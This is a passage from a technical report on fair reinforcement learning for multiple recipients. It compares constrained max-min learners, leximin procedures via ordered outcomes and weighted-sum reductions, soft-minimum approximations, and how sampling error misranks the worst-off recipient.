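| Average | 203.7; 641.5 | 275.3; 98.8 | 77,757; −20,434 |
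| Random actions | 227.8; 433.9 | 146.5; 48.2 | 82,698; −27,523 |

Only the two constrained learners stayed within the limits, and of these, constrained max-min had the higher minimum return in all three problems. In the building, its minimum return was only 4 per cent below ARAM's. At the junction, it was 28 per cent worse than ARAM's, and the limit removed about 70 per cent of ARAM's improvement over random signals. The worst-off lane did slightly worse under the constrained average learner than under random signals.

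The constrained max-min learner did not always find the best policy. On the robot, it used only 28.3 of the 50 units of energy allowed. With a stricter limit of 40, it used 36.5 and its lowest return was slightly higher, at 92.9. Any policy that meets the stricter limit also meets the looser one, so the best achievable lowest return cannot fall as the limit rises.

Among the learners without constraints, ARAM's lowest return was only 2 to 4 per cent better than the average learner's in each of the three problems, and the smoothing method did worse than the average learner on the robot and at the junction. The average learner in these tests used the same kind of policy-based algorithm as ARAM, whereas in the 2025 paper it was a deep Q-network. This suggests that much of the large gap in the 2025 traffic results came from the difference in learning algorithms rather than from the fairness objective.

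A designer still has to decide what counts as a constraint and where to set its limit, and the paper calls both choices difficult. They matter because a constraint takes priority over the worst-off recipient, however much that recipient loses. The limits also apply only to expected totals, so a building that meets its power budget on average may still exceed it on many days.

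## Leximin by successive optimization

Hard constraints can also extend max-min to leximin. Once a learner has maximized the lowest return, the designer can make that value a constraint and maximize the second-lowest return, then do the same for the third, and so on.

### One value at a time

With $n$ recipients, the procedure takes $n$ steps. Step $k$ maximizes the $k$-th lowest return among the policies whose $k-1$ lowest returns match the values from the earlier steps. If A, B and C are the only policies, step 1 rules out A and step 2 rules out B. This method is often called progressive filling.

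Abernethy, Schapire and Syed (2024), in *Lexicographic Optimization*, prove that the procedure ends at a leximin-optimal vector if every step finds its exact optimum. They also prove that a closed, bounded and convex set contains only one such vector. Leximin ties two different vectors only when one is a reordering of the other, and their average, which a convex set also contains, is better than both. For example, (1.5, 1.5) is better than (1, 2) and (2, 1). If a designer can mix policies, there is therefore only one leximin-optimal value vector, but there are often many max-min-optimal ones.

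### Sums of the lowest returns

Requiring the $k$-th lowest return to be at least some value makes optimization difficult because the policies that satisfy this constraint may not form a convex set, which both linear programming and the game with a weight player need. For example, the policies with value vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have a second-lowest return of 1, but a coin flip between them gives (0.5, 0.5), whose second-lowest return is 0.5.

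Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021) met this problem in *Lexicographically Fair Learning*, where they applied leximin to prediction errors across demographic groups, starting with the group with the highest error. They prove that the problem disappears if the earlier steps are solved exactly. In the example, only the coin flip achieves the highest possible minimum return, 0.5, so no non-convexity remains at step 2. Their proof replaces each sorted value with a sum.

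The ordered-outcomes method of Ogryczak and Śliwiński, which *Leximin Approximation* (2023) sets out step by step, makes the same substitution. Let $L_t(v)$ be the sum of the $t$ lowest returns, as in the linear program for Gini welfare. Step $t$ solves

$$\max_d \; L_t(v(d)) - \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} z_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_\ell(v(d)) \ge \sum_{i=1}^{\ell} z_i \;\text{ for every } \ell < t,$$

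and records the result as $z_t$. The earlier steps have already raised the sum of the $t-1$ lowest returns as far as it will go, so any further gain in $L_t$ has to come from the $t$-th lowest return. With mixtures of A, B and C, step 1 gives $z_1 = 3$. Step 2 maximizes the sum of the two lowest returns among mixtures of B and C, and gets 7 at C, so $z_2 = 4$. Step 3 gets a total of 12, so $z_3 = 5$. Policy A has a higher sum at every step after the first, but it violates the constraint from step 1.

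Requiring $L_\ell$ to be at least some number means that every set of $\ell$ recipients must have at least that total, which gives one linear constraint per set. Diana and colleagues write out all of these constraints, 65,535 for 16 recipients. The auxiliary variables from the Gini program express the same requirement with $t(n+1)$ extra variables at step $t$, or 272 at the last step for 16 recipients. If the model is known and small, solving $n$ linear programs over visit frequencies finds an exact leximin policy. The ordered-outcomes method also avoids the steeply decreasing weights that Gini welfare needs to reproduce leximin.

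### Reducing leximin to weighted sums

For larger problems, Hartman and colleagues show how to reach leximin with a solver that only maximizes weighted sums. They consider choices among many deterministic options, with lotteries allowed. In reinforcement learning, the options are deterministic policies. With just ten states and four actions in each, there are over a million policies, too many to list in practice, but an ordinary learner can find the best one for any given weights.

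The reduction runs the ordered-outcomes method and finds each $z_t$ by bisection, guessing a value, testing whether it is attainable, and halving the range. Each test computes the smallest total probability that a lottery must put on policies to meet all the targets so far. If the total is at most 1, the guess is attainable, and any leftover probability can go to an option that gives everyone 0. In the problem where the actions give rewards (1, 0) and (0, 3), a target of 0.6 for both recipients needs probability 0.6 on action 1 and 0.2 on action 2, or 0.8 in total. A target of 0.9 needs 1.2, so it is unattainable. Bisection converges to 0.75, where the total is exactly 1.

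The test is a linear program with one variable per policy. Its dual has few variables but one constraint per policy,

$$\sum_i c_i\, v_i(\pi) \le 1,$$

where the weights $c_i$ come from the dual variables. Checking a million constraints then takes one call to the solver, which finds the policy with the highest weighted return. If that return is above 1, the policy's constraint fails. In the example, weights of (1, 1) give action 2 a score of 3, so they violate its constraint, while weights of (1, 1/3) give both actions a score of 1 and satisfy every constraint.

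The ellipsoid method uses these answers to search for the best weights. It keeps an ellipsoid that contains the solution, tests its center, and cuts away the half that the answer rules out. The number of cuts grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Only the policies that caused cuts are needed for the lottery, so a small linear program over them gives the final probabilities.

If an imperfect solver always reaches at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the best weighted return, the method's result is still at least as good, in the leximin ranking, as $\alpha$ times every achievable vector. Such a solver can miss violations, so the method may overestimate the probability that a target needs by a factor of up to $1/\alpha$. But a target that needs a probability of at most $\alpha$ will still pass. This includes $\alpha$ times any achievable vector, because the designer can run the corresponding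 lottery with probability $\alpha$ and give everyone 0 otherwise. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the lowest return in the example would be at least 0.675.

Hartman and colleagues apply the reduction to three problems outside reinforcement learning. The first is dividing indivisible items, where a lottery again avoids the NP-hard search for a single max-min allocation. If each recipient's value for a bundle is the sum of the item values, giving each item to whoever has the highest weighted value for it maximizes the weighted sum, so the reduction produces a leximin lottery in polynomial time. If items have diminishing value, a randomized solver guarantees about 63 per cent of the optimum with high probability, and doing better is NP-hard. The other two problems are lotteries for places at an event and for public projects within a budget, where maximizing the weighted sum is a knapsack problem.

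### What a reinforcement learner would have to supply

The reduction needs a solver that performs well for every set of non-negative weights, since the ellipsoid method chooses them. *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models* (2026) studies how much simulated data this guarantee requires. Exact solvers exist for small problems with a known model. In deep reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ is unknown and may vary with the weights.

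The solver does not have to meet its guarantee every time. Hartman and colleagues call it several times on the same weights and keep the best answer. The number of repeats grows only logarithmically with the total number of calls. The argument relies on independent failures and exact knowledge of each option's value. A learner has to estimate the returns of its policies, so it may keep the wrong policy.

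The returns must also be non-negative, and Hartman and colleagues leave negative ones as an open problem. A designer can add a constant to every return without changing the leximin ranking, but the factor $\alpha$ then applies to the shifted returns. Suppose the best attainable lowest return is −1,000 and no return is below −2,000. Adding 2,000 makes the lowest return 1,000, and a factor of 0.9 guarantees 900, or −1,100 in the original units. If the designer can only rule out returns below −10,000, the constant must be 10,000, and the same factor guarantees only −1,900 in the original units.

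The option that gives everyone 0 is less of an obstacle. If no real policy does this, the designer can add an imaginary policy that does and replace it at the end with any real policy, which will give nobody less than 0.

The number of solver calls may be the largest obstacle. With 16 recipients and 20 bisection steps for each value, the method runs 320 tests, each of which may call the solver many times. ERAM took six hours for a 16-lane junction, so even one such training run per test would take about 80 days in total. Starting each run from an earlier policy would shorten this.

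The output is a lottery over policies, so it is fair in expected returns but may be unfair in every individual run. With an exact solver, every policy in the lottery is at least Pareto efficient.

### Fixed priority orders

The problem is easier when the designer knows in advance which objective comes first. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) maximizes the return on one reward, then maximizes the return on a second among the policies that achieve the first maximum, and continues down a fixed list. A natural use is to put safety first and performance second. Park and colleagues' constraints require the designer to set a limit, whereas this method finds the best attainable level of safety and keeps that level while optimizing performance.

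The value-based version learns to predict future returns separately for each reward. In each state, it discards every action whose predicted return on the top reward is more than a tolerance $\tau$ below the best, then filters the remaining actions by the next reward in the same way. The policy-based version uses Lagrange multipliers to improve one reward while keeping the higher-priority returns within $\tau$ of the levels already reached. It learns at several speeds so that higher priorities converge first, and $\tau$ shrinks during training.

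For small problems, Skalse and colleagues prove that the value-based version converges to a lexicographically optimal policy if $\tau$ is smaller than the smallest difference between the values of any two actions, which is unknown before training. This condition presumably covers only actions whose values differ, because read literally it would also exclude exact ties, and the top reward alone would then determine every action. For any $\tau$, they prove that the returns on the top two rewards end up at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$ below their targets, which is $100\tau$ at $\gamma = 0.99$, but this guarantee does not extend to a third reward.

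*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) applies the same filtering, with a tolerance at each layer, to routing problems in which one cost is the worst value along the route. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) gives an axiomatic basis for decision processes with lexicographic rewards.

Leximin has no fixed priority order over recipients, because the policy determines who is worst off. In the problem with payoffs (1, 0) and (0, 3), putting recipient 1 first gives (1, 0) and putting recipient 2 first gives (0, 3), but the leximin outcome is (0.75, 0.75). In the value-based version with recipient 1 first, slack makes the outcome jump from (1, 0) to (0, 3) when $\tau$ reaches 1. A policy-based learner with fixed slack $\tau$ would reach $(1-\tau, 3\tau)$, which is the leximin outcome at $\tau = 0.25$, but choosing that slack requires already knowing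 the max-min value. A fixed order gives the leximin outcome when the order of recipients from worst off to best off is the same whatever the system does, as with recipients 1, 2 and 3 under policy C.

### How small errors grow

A learner never solves a step of the leximin procedure exactly. Suppose the achievable value vectors lie on the segment between (1, 5, 9) and (0.999, 6, 6.1). The leximin optimum is (1, 5, 9). If step 1 accepts a lowest return $e$ below the optimum, step 2 can raise the second-lowest return by moving along the segment, which lowers the third recipient's return.

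| Error $e$ in step 1 | Result | Loss to recipient 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 5, 9) | 0 |
| 0.0001 | (0.9999, 5.1, 8.71) | 0.29 |
| 0.0005 | (0.9995, 5.5, 7.55) | 1.45 |
| 0.001 | (0.999, 6, 6.1) | 2.9 |

The loss is up to $2{,}900e$ for errors $e$ up to 0.001, so an error of a tenth of a per cent in the lowest return can reduce recipient 3's return by about a third. This sensitivity is partly due to leximin itself. If the lowest returns were equal, leximin would rank the vector with 6 in second place higher, but a difference of 0.001 between them is enough to reverse the ranking.

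Diana and colleagues reported this effect with three groups. One model has error rates of $(0.5,\, 0.5,\, 0)$ and another has $(0.5 + 2\alpha,\, 0,\, 0.5)$, where $\alpha > 0$. The exact solution is the first model, since it has the lowest maximum error. If the procedure allows a maximum of $0.5 + \alpha$, it can mix the models equally and get $(0.5 + \alpha,\, 0.25,\, 0.25)$. The lowest error rate then rises from 0 to 0.25, however small $\alpha$ is.

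Abernethy and colleagues call a set lexicographically stable if such losses shrink to zero as the errors do. That is, for every $\delta > 0$ there is an error level $\varepsilon > 0$ such that, if every step is within $\varepsilon$ of its optimum, no entry of the sorted result is $\delta$ or more below its leximin value. The segment is stable because the loss shrinks in proportion to $e$. The example from Diana and colleagues is also stable for any fixed $\alpha$, but they use it to show that no single error level works for every problem.

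Abernethy and colleagues prove that every convex polytope is stable. With finitely many states and actions and one central policy, the achievable value vectors form a convex polytope, so leximin over expected returns is stable in all such problems. But the theorem does not limit how much the errors grow. If the second endpoint of the segment were (0.999999, 6, 6.1), the factor would be 2.9 million.

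Convexity alone does not guarantee that small errors at each step lead to a small error in the result. Abernethy and colleagues construct a convex set with a curved boundary whose leximin optimum is (0, 0, 1). With an error of $\varepsilon$ per step, the procedure can return $(-\varepsilon^2,\, \varepsilon/2,\, 3/4)$, so the third recipient loses 0.25 even when $\varepsilon$ is one in a million. Near the optimum, the second recipient can gain $\varepsilon/2$ while the first loses only $\varepsilon^2$, and the ratio of gain to loss grows without bound as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. On a polytope, the flat faces bound this ratio.

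In deep reinforcement learning, the set of achievable returns is usually not a polytope. An entropy bonus adds a curved term to the returns, so the set of achievable regularized returns has a curved boundary. A neural network of limited size cannot represent every policy, and the value vectors it can reach need not form a convex set. Abernethy and colleagues give an unstable example without convexity, made of two line segments with eight or more recipients. The guarantee therefore does not cover neural or entropy-regularized policies, although a particular problem may still be stable.

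### What counts as approximately leximin

A learner cannot find an exact leximin optimum, so the designer must decide which approximations to accept. Hartman and colleagues compare three definitions of approximate leximin on four possible outcomes, with a tolerance of 10 per cent. The leximin optimum is (10, 10, 100).

| Sorted value vector | Entry by entry | No much better alternative | Scaled comparison |
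|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10, 100) | yes | yes | yes |
| (9, 9, 90) | yes | no | yes |
| (9, 50, 50) | no | yes | yes |
| (8, 1000, 1000) | no | no | no |

The entry-by-entry definition requires each sorted entry to reach 90 per cent of its value at the optimum. Abernethy and colleagues use an additive form of it. The definition excludes (9, 50, 50) because the highest return is too low, although leximin ranks that vector above (9, 9, 90).

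*Leximin Approximation* rejects an outcome if its value at some position is less than 90 per cent of an alternative's, and the alternative is no worse at any lower position. This rule excludes (9, 9, 90) because (9, 50, 50) has the same lowest return and a much higher second-lowest return.

The reduction to weighted sums guarantees the scaled comparison, which requires the outcome to rank at least as high as every achievable vector scaled to 90 per cent. Hartman and colleagues prove that this is weaker than both of the other comparisons, and they leave open whether a weighted-sum solver can deliver the stronger guarantee from the 2023 paper. If C is the optimum, the scaled vector is (2.7, 3.6, 4.5), and an outcome of (2.8, 2.8, 2.8) passes because its lowest entry is higher, even though the second and third recipients lose much more than 10 per cent.

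Diana and colleagues define approximate fairness in a way that tolerates the instability. A model is approximately fair if it is nearly optimal for some sequence of small slacks, so both (0.5, 0.5, 0) and $(0.5 + \alpha,\, 0.25,\, 0.25)$ qualify. This makes it possible to prove that if a model is approximately fair on a large enough sample, it is also approximately fair on the population, but it treats very different outcomes for the third group as equally acceptable.

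### One sharp soft minimum instead of many steps

The soft minimum, which earlier sections used to approximate max-min, can also approximate leximin. Maximizing it is the same as minimizing the exponential loss

$$L_c(v) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-c v_i}.$$

When $c$ is large, the lowest return dominates the sum. Among policies with the same lowest return, the second lowest dominates what remains, and so on. Abernethy and colleagues prove that on any lexicographically stable set the minimizer approaches the leximin optimum as $c$ grows. *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (2026) uses the same idea for cooperative games. It derives its convergence result for exact minimizers from an older theorem by Alvarez (2000) and credits Abernethy and colleagues with results on approximate minimizers and on speed.

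On the segment between (1, 5, 9) and (0.999, 6, 6.1), the soft minimum does better than the stepwise procedure does with a small error. At $c = 1$ its best point is about (0.999, 5.7, 6.9), but for any $c$ above 1.73 the best point is exactly (1, 5, 9). The second recipient already has 5, so further gains to it reduce the loss very little.

The speed of convergence depends on the recipient's rank. The two lowest returns are never more than $\log(n)/c$ below their leximin values, even on unstable sets. Abernethy and colleagues prove that no such bound holds from the third lowest return upwards. Their example is the segment between $(\epsilon, \epsilon, 1)$ and $(0, 2/3, 2/3)$ for a tiny $\epsilon$, where leximin chooses the first endpoint. With $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, the soft minimum chooses the second endpoint for every $c$ up to 19, which leaves the highest return a third below its leximin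 value. At $c = 100$ the highest return is still about 0.07 short, compared with a bound of 0.011 for the two lowest.

Convergence can be arbitrarily slow in theory, but only for extreme problems. At $c = 1{,}000$, the third recipient would be a third short only if $\epsilon$ were about $10^{-290}$. Many people would not object to a rule under which one recipient loses a millionth of a unit so that another gains two thirds of a unit.

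Numerical precision is a more practical limit. The convergence theorem covers an approximate minimizer only if its loss is within $e^{-cM}$ of the minimum, where $M$ is the largest absolute return. For the segment with returns of up to 9, that is about $10^{-8}$ at $c = 2$ and $10^{-39}$ at $c = 10$. The iterative procedure was difficult because it needed exact steps, and this approach has a similar difficulty because it needs an extremely precise minimum.

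ERAM's objective is a soft minimum with $c = 1/\tau_w$, so in principle it approaches leximin, not just max-min, as $\tau_w$ shrinks. But at the $\tau_w$ of 0.05 that its designers used, $c$ is 20, and a recipient whose return is 10 units above the lowest gets about $e^{-200}$ times the weight of the lowest. Single-precision arithmetic rounds this to zero, so once the lowest return stops rising, the policy gets no training signal to improve the returns of recipients that far ahead. Rescaling the returns or using a larger $\tau_w$ would avoid this, but would also weaken the priority for the worst off.

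### Multiplicative weights with a shrinking step

The weight player from the max-min game can minimize the exponential loss too. In the multiplicative weights method, the policy in each round is the best one for the current weights, and the weight player then sets

$$w_i \;\propto\; \exp\Big(-\eta_t \sum_{s=1}^{t} v_i(\pi_s)\Big),$$

where $\eta_t$ is the step size and the sum runs over all rounds so far. The result is the average of all the policies. With a constant $\eta_t$, the average still solves the max-min problem. But Umar Syed, one of the three authors of *Lexicographic Optimization*, had shown in 2010 that it can fail to reach leximin, even in games with three recipients and four policies.

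Abernethy and colleagues repair this by setting $\eta_t = c/t$. The weights are then the soft minimum weights at the recipients' average returns so far, instead of depending on their totals. Each round moves the average policy in the direction that raises the soft minimum fastest, with a step of size $1/t$. This is the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, a standard method for smooth convex problems, and its error after $T$ rounds is at most of order $c \log(T)/T$.

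With payoffs (1, 0) and (0, 3) and $c = 10$, the policy takes action 1 whenever recipient 2's average return exceeds recipient 1's by more than 0.11, and action 2 otherwise. The average returns settle at (0.72, 0.83), which is the soft minimum solution from the earlier table.

For a fixed $c$, the method converges to the soft minimum solution. It reaches leximin on a polytope only if $c$ also grows, and because of the precision required, the number of rounds in these bounds rises exponentially with $c$. Each round is a complete training run on one weighted reward, but the method needs no bisection or ellipsoids and works with any learner that can maximize a weighted sum.

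Diana and colleagues use a related game for the stepwise procedure. At step $j$, an "auditor" sorts the groups by error and finds the number $r \le j$ for which the sum of the $r$ highest errors exceeds its target by the most. Sorting avoids a search through exponentially many constraints. The auditor then puts equal weight on those $r$ groups, and the learner updates its model on the weighted errors. The same auditor could sort returns instead of errors, with a reinforcement learner in place of the prediction model.

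### Direct leximin learning

Searches of preprints since 2025 found no reinforcement learning algorithm that learns leximin policies directly. The searches did not cover bandit problems, which have no changing state.

The closest recent work optimizes objectives other than leximin. Siddique and colleagues adjust policies at run time for generalized Gini welfare, and compare this method with learners that optimize Gini welfare during training on species conservation, a four-room maze and a harvesting problem. Tu and colleagues cover a class of concave fairness functions that excludes leximin, because no continuous function ranks all value vectors as leximin does.

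In supervised learning, Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, name leximin as the remedy for the ties that max-min leaves when there are more than two groups, but they optimize max-min. They measure how well a group does by the share of the possible improvement over a baseline model that it receives. This measure could still help with leximin because it does not depend on the units of the group's losses.

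In their example, one model predicts income from age for white and non-white workers in North Dakota, where the non-white group has about ten times as much room for improvement. Minimizing the largest absolute shortfall left the white group worse off than the baseline, with −74 per cent of its possible improvement, while the non-white group got 82 per cent. The relative measure gave both groups 57 per cent. A leximin learner could use these shares of possible improvement in place of raw returns, but it would first have to train a separate policy for each recipient to find the best possible return.

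## Estimation error about who is worst off

All the methods so far use the recipients' expected returns to find the lowest one, set weights or fix the targets of a leximin procedure. A learner never observes these returns, only averages over a limited number of sampled runs, so chance can make the wrong recipient look worst off.

### Misranking, bias and noisy gradients

Suppose two recipients have expected returns of 10 and 11, and each return varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5. If the returns vary independently, the difference between their averages over $m$ runs has a standard error of $5\sqrt{2/m}$, which is 1.41 for 25 runs and 0.71 for 100. The learner ranks the wrong recipient last about 24 per cent of the time with 25 runs and 8 per cent of the time with 100. Competition for a shared resource makes mistakes more common, because a run that gives one recipient more leaves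 less for the other. With 25 runs, the error rate rises to 31 per cent if the correlation between the returns is −1 and falls to 16 per cent if it is 0.5.

The lowest estimate is also too low on average, even if each estimate is right on average. This is Jensen's inequality again:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_i \hat v_i\big] \;\le\; \min_i v_i,$$

where $\hat v_i$ is the average of recipient $i$'s sampled returns. Taking the minimum picks out whoever had the worst luck. If the true values are equal and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the lowest of 10 estimates is on average 1.5 standard errors too low, and the lowest of 1,000 is 3.2 standard errors too low. With 25 runs and a standard deviation of 5, the standard error is 1, so 1,000 recipients who all expect 10 have a lowest estimate of about 6.8.

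The bias works against policies that equalize returns, as max-min policies often do. Suppose one policy gives ten recipients 10 each, and another gives one recipient 9.5 and the other nine 20. The first is better under max-min. With 25 runs per policy, the lowest estimate averages 8.5 for the first policy and 9.5 for the second, so a designer who compares lowest estimates will usually choose the second by mistake. The first policy's bias falls to 0.5, the true gap between the two minimums, only after about 240 runs.

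When each agent's expected return is estimated from a single run, the average of the lowest estimate is exactly the expected minimum, the alternative objective discussed earlier in the report. Larger batches move the learner's effective objective from the expected minimum towards the minimum of expected returns.

One remedy is to use one set of runs to find the apparent worst-off recipient and a fresh set to estimate that recipient's return. The fresh estimate leaves out the bad luck that led to the selection. On average, though, it overestimates the lowest return, because the learner sometimes selects a recipient who is not the worst off. With 25 runs in each set and true returns of 10 and 11, it averages 10.24.

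Training only on the recipient with the lowest estimate can also make the gradient noisier, because the learner ignores the other recipients' returns, which could have averaged out some of the randomness. If the recipients' returns vary independently and equally, and the learner subtracts a baseline from each, the noise in a gradient with weights $w_i$ is proportional to $\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$. This is 1 when one recipient has all the weight, 0.72 for the soft minimum weights of policy C at $c = 1$ (0.67, 0.24 and 0.09), and 0.58 for equal weights on three recipients.

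### What a wrong ranking costs

A wrong ranking of two nearly equal recipients does little damage to the max-min objective. Suppose the learner knows every recipient's value within $e$ for every policy it compares. The lowest estimate for any policy is then within $e$ of that policy's true minimum. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest estimated minimum and $\pi^*$ the true max-min policy. Then

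$$\min_i v_i(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \min_i \hat v_i(\hat\pi) - e \;\ge\; \min_i \hat v_i(\pi^*) - e \;\ge\; \min_i v_i(\pi^*) - 2e.$$

The first and last steps use the accuracy of the estimates, and the middle step holds because $\hat\pi$ has the highest estimated minimum. The chosen policy's true minimum is therefore at most $2e$ below the best possible minimum.

In the example with values of 10 and 11, suppose the learner has one extra unit to give away. Giving it to recipient 1 produces (11, 11), and giving it to recipient 2 produces (10, 12). If the learner overestimates recipient 1's value by 0.6 and underestimates recipient 2's by 0.6, its estimates are 10.6 and 10.4, so it gives the unit to recipient 2. The minimum is then 10 instead of 11, a loss of 1, which is within the bound of 1.2. The learner can confuse two recipients only if their values differ by at most $2e$, so it still identifies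 the worst-off recipient correctly when that recipient is worse off than the rest by more than $2e$.

The bound also holds for the soft minimum and for Gini welfare with weights that add up to 1, since neither can change by more than the largest error in any return. It covers both systematic and random errors, but more runs reduce only the random ones. If a sensor never records some of a recipient's losses, $e$ stays large however long the learner trains. The bound does not cover leximin procedures, where the same errors can grow from one step to the next.

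### How many runs it takes

Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of runs needed for a given accuracy. If each return lies between 0 and $R$, the average of $m$ independent runs is more than $e$ from the true value with probability at most $2\exp(-2me^2/R^2)$. The chance that this happens to any of $n$ recipients is at most $n$ times as large. Setting this total to a tolerated failure probability $q$ and solving for $m$ gives

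$$m \;\ge\; \frac{R^2}{2e^2}\,\ln\frac{2n}{q}.$$

With returns between 0 and 20, an accuracy of 1 and a failure probability of 5 per cent, 10 recipients need 1,199 runs and 1,000 recipients need 2,120. The number of runs less than doubles when there are 100 times as many recipients, because each run provides a return for every recipient. The runs must be independent, but the recipients' returns within a run may depend on each other in any way.

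This count is for evaluating one fixed policy. *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) finds the same logarithm in the harder problem of learning a near-optimal policy for each of $M$ known reward functions. Its algorithm needs about $S A H^3 \log M / e^2$ runs, up to further logarithmic factors, with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per run. The algorithm optimizes each reward separately rather than maximizing the lowest return.

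If each run reveals only one recipient's return, every recipient needs its own runs, and the number each needs still grows with the logarithm of the number of recipients. In the example, 10 recipients would need about 12,000 runs in total, and 1,000 recipients would need 2.1 million. If chance decides whose return the learner sees, the total depends on the recipient seen least often. A group that appears in 1 per cent of runs needs about 100 times as many runs as it would if every run included it.

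No learner can avoid this dependence altogether. *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (2026) proves a lower bound for classification, where each example belongs to certain groups and the learner tries to do well on all of them. Even with only two candidate classifiers, some group's excess error can be at least proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(\text{number of groups})}{\text{samples} \times \text{the group's share}}}.$$

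The denominator is the number of samples that the group can expect to have.

Some guarantees look better because they allow larger errors for small groups. *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) shows that about $(d + \log k)/\varepsilon^2$ samples are enough for $k$ groups, where $d$ measures the complexity of the candidate predictors. But $\varepsilon$ limits each group's excess error multiplied by its share of the population. For a group with a 1 per cent share, $\varepsilon = 0.001$ allows an excess error of 0.1. Max-min does not weight groups by size, and the smallest group may be the worst off.

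A designer who controls the sampling can collect more data on a small group without favouring it in the objective. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) distinguishes a group's share of the sample, which determines how much information the learner has about it, from its welfare weight, which determines how much its losses count. The designer can also use fewer runs for recipients who are clearly well off. If the lowest return is 10 and another recipient's is 20, estimating the second return to within 4 is enough to rule that recipient out as the worst off, and takes a sixteenth of the runs needed to estimate it to within 1.

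### Following the lowest estimate

The simplest learning method ignores these errors. *Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning*, by Peizhong Ju, Arnob Ghosh and Ness Shroff, describes the max-min version. The learner gives all the weight to the recipient with the lowest average return in a batch of runs, and estimates that recipient's policy gradient from the same batch.

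The paper calls its gradient estimate "unbiased", but a footnote defines this as approaching the true gradient as the batch grows. Statisticians call that property consistency, and it allows large errors in small batches. In the earlier problem where the two actions give returns of (1, 0) and (0, 1), the recipient who looks worst off in a batch of one run is always the one who got nothing. The gradient estimate multiplies that recipient's return by the gradient of the log-probability of the action taken, so it is always zero. A policy that chooses action 1 nine times in ten will therefore never change, although its true minimum expected return is 0.1 and could be 0.5.

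The experiment had two recipients, two states, two actions and runs of three steps. Each true reward lay between 0.15 and 0.95, and the observed reward differed from it by at most 0.05. With 20 runs per update and a small neural network, the method came close to the best max-min value within 1,000 updates in ten repetitions. The experiment did not vary the noise or the batch size, and the method's rate of convergence was left for others to study. With two recipients and so little reward noise, the experiment provides little evidence about misranking.

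### Hard, soft and Gini weights under the same noise

The table compares weighting rules for the recipients with true values of 10 and 11. Each cell gives the weight on recipient 1, who is truly worst off. The second column is the weight the rule would assign given the true values. The other columns show the average weight and its standard deviation under independent, normally distributed estimation errors. The Gini weights are 2/3 for the lower estimate and 1/3 for the other.

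| Rule | True values | 25 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard selection | 1 | 0.76 ± 0.43 | 0.92 ± 0.27 |
| Soft minimum, $c = 10$ | 1.00 | 0.76 ± 0.40 | 0.91 ± 0.24 |
| Soft minimum, $c = 1$ | 0.73 | 0.68 ± 0.24 | 0.71 ± 0.13 |
| Gini, 2/3 and 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.59 ± 0.14 | 0.64 ± 0.09 |

Hard selection puts all the weight on the wrong recipient whenever it misranks the recipients. The sharp soft minimum does almost the same, because the typical error in the gap is much larger than $1/c$. With $c = 1$, a small error changes the soft minimum's weights only slightly. Gini weights also jump when an error reverses the ranking, but only a third as far as with hard selection. The milder rules are less sensitive to these errors because they give the worst off less priority, which is also why several of them chose policy A earlier.

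Noise makes hard selection act like a soft minimum on average. With 25 runs, its weights average 0.76 and 0.24, which match those of a soft minimum with $c$ of about 1.15 at the true values. Each update still follows only one recipient, so the gradient is less steady than a soft minimum's.

The bias in these weights slows learning. *Joint Optimization of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Policy Gradient Based Algorithm* (2021) proves that using estimated returns in the derivative of a nonlinear welfare function biases the policy gradient. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ganesh and Aggarwal, 2026) shows that if the derivative changes at a bounded rate, this bias shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{B}$ for a batch of $B$ runs. Earlier policy-gradient methods therefore needed on the order of $1/e^4$ samples to come within $e$ of the best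 welfare, compared with $1/e^2$ for a single reward.

Their remedy simulates a large batch while collecting few runs on average. The learner draws a random level $Q$, which equals $q$ with probability $2^{-q}$, and collects $2^Q$ runs. It estimates the weights from one run and adds $2^Q$ times the difference between the estimate from all the runs and the estimate from the first half. If $2^Q$ exceeds a cap, the learner collects one run and adds no correction. The intermediate estimates cancel on average, so the result has the same expected value as an estimate from the largest permitted batch. With a cap of 1,024, the learner collects about 10 runs on average. The weights vary more, however, because a rare large level multiplies the correction by up to 1,024. If the welfare function is smoother still, the ordinary estimate from $B$ runs has a bias of order $1/B$, and the standard natural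 policy gradient reaches the $1/e^2$ sample complexity without the correction.

Both results assume that the policy's log-probabilities change smoothly with its parameters and that no direction in parameter space leaves the policy almost unchanged. They also leave an error that depends on how well the policy class can represent good policies. The soft minimum satisfies the smoothness conditions for any fixed $c$, but the exact minimum does not, because its derivative jumps where two returns tie. To bring the soft minimum within $e$ of the exact minimum, $c$ must be about $\log(n)/e$. The smoothness constants grow with $c$, so the $1/e^2$ rate does not automatically carry over to max-min.

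Nash welfare is far more sensitive to estimation error than any rule in the table when someone's return is near zero. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (2021) considers two groups, one that always gets 1 and one that gets 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. The Nash welfare is $\sqrt p$. With $p = 0.01$ and 100 samples from the second group, there is a 37 per cent chance that all of them are 0. The estimated Nash welfare is then 0 instead of 0.1, while the estimated minimum is off by only 0.01. If the designer can weight the groups, no fixed number of samples is enough for all such problems. With a weight of 0.05 on the second group and $p$ of one in a million, the true welfare is 0.5, but a learner would need about a million samples from that group to see a nonzero return.

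### Regret bounds for max-min

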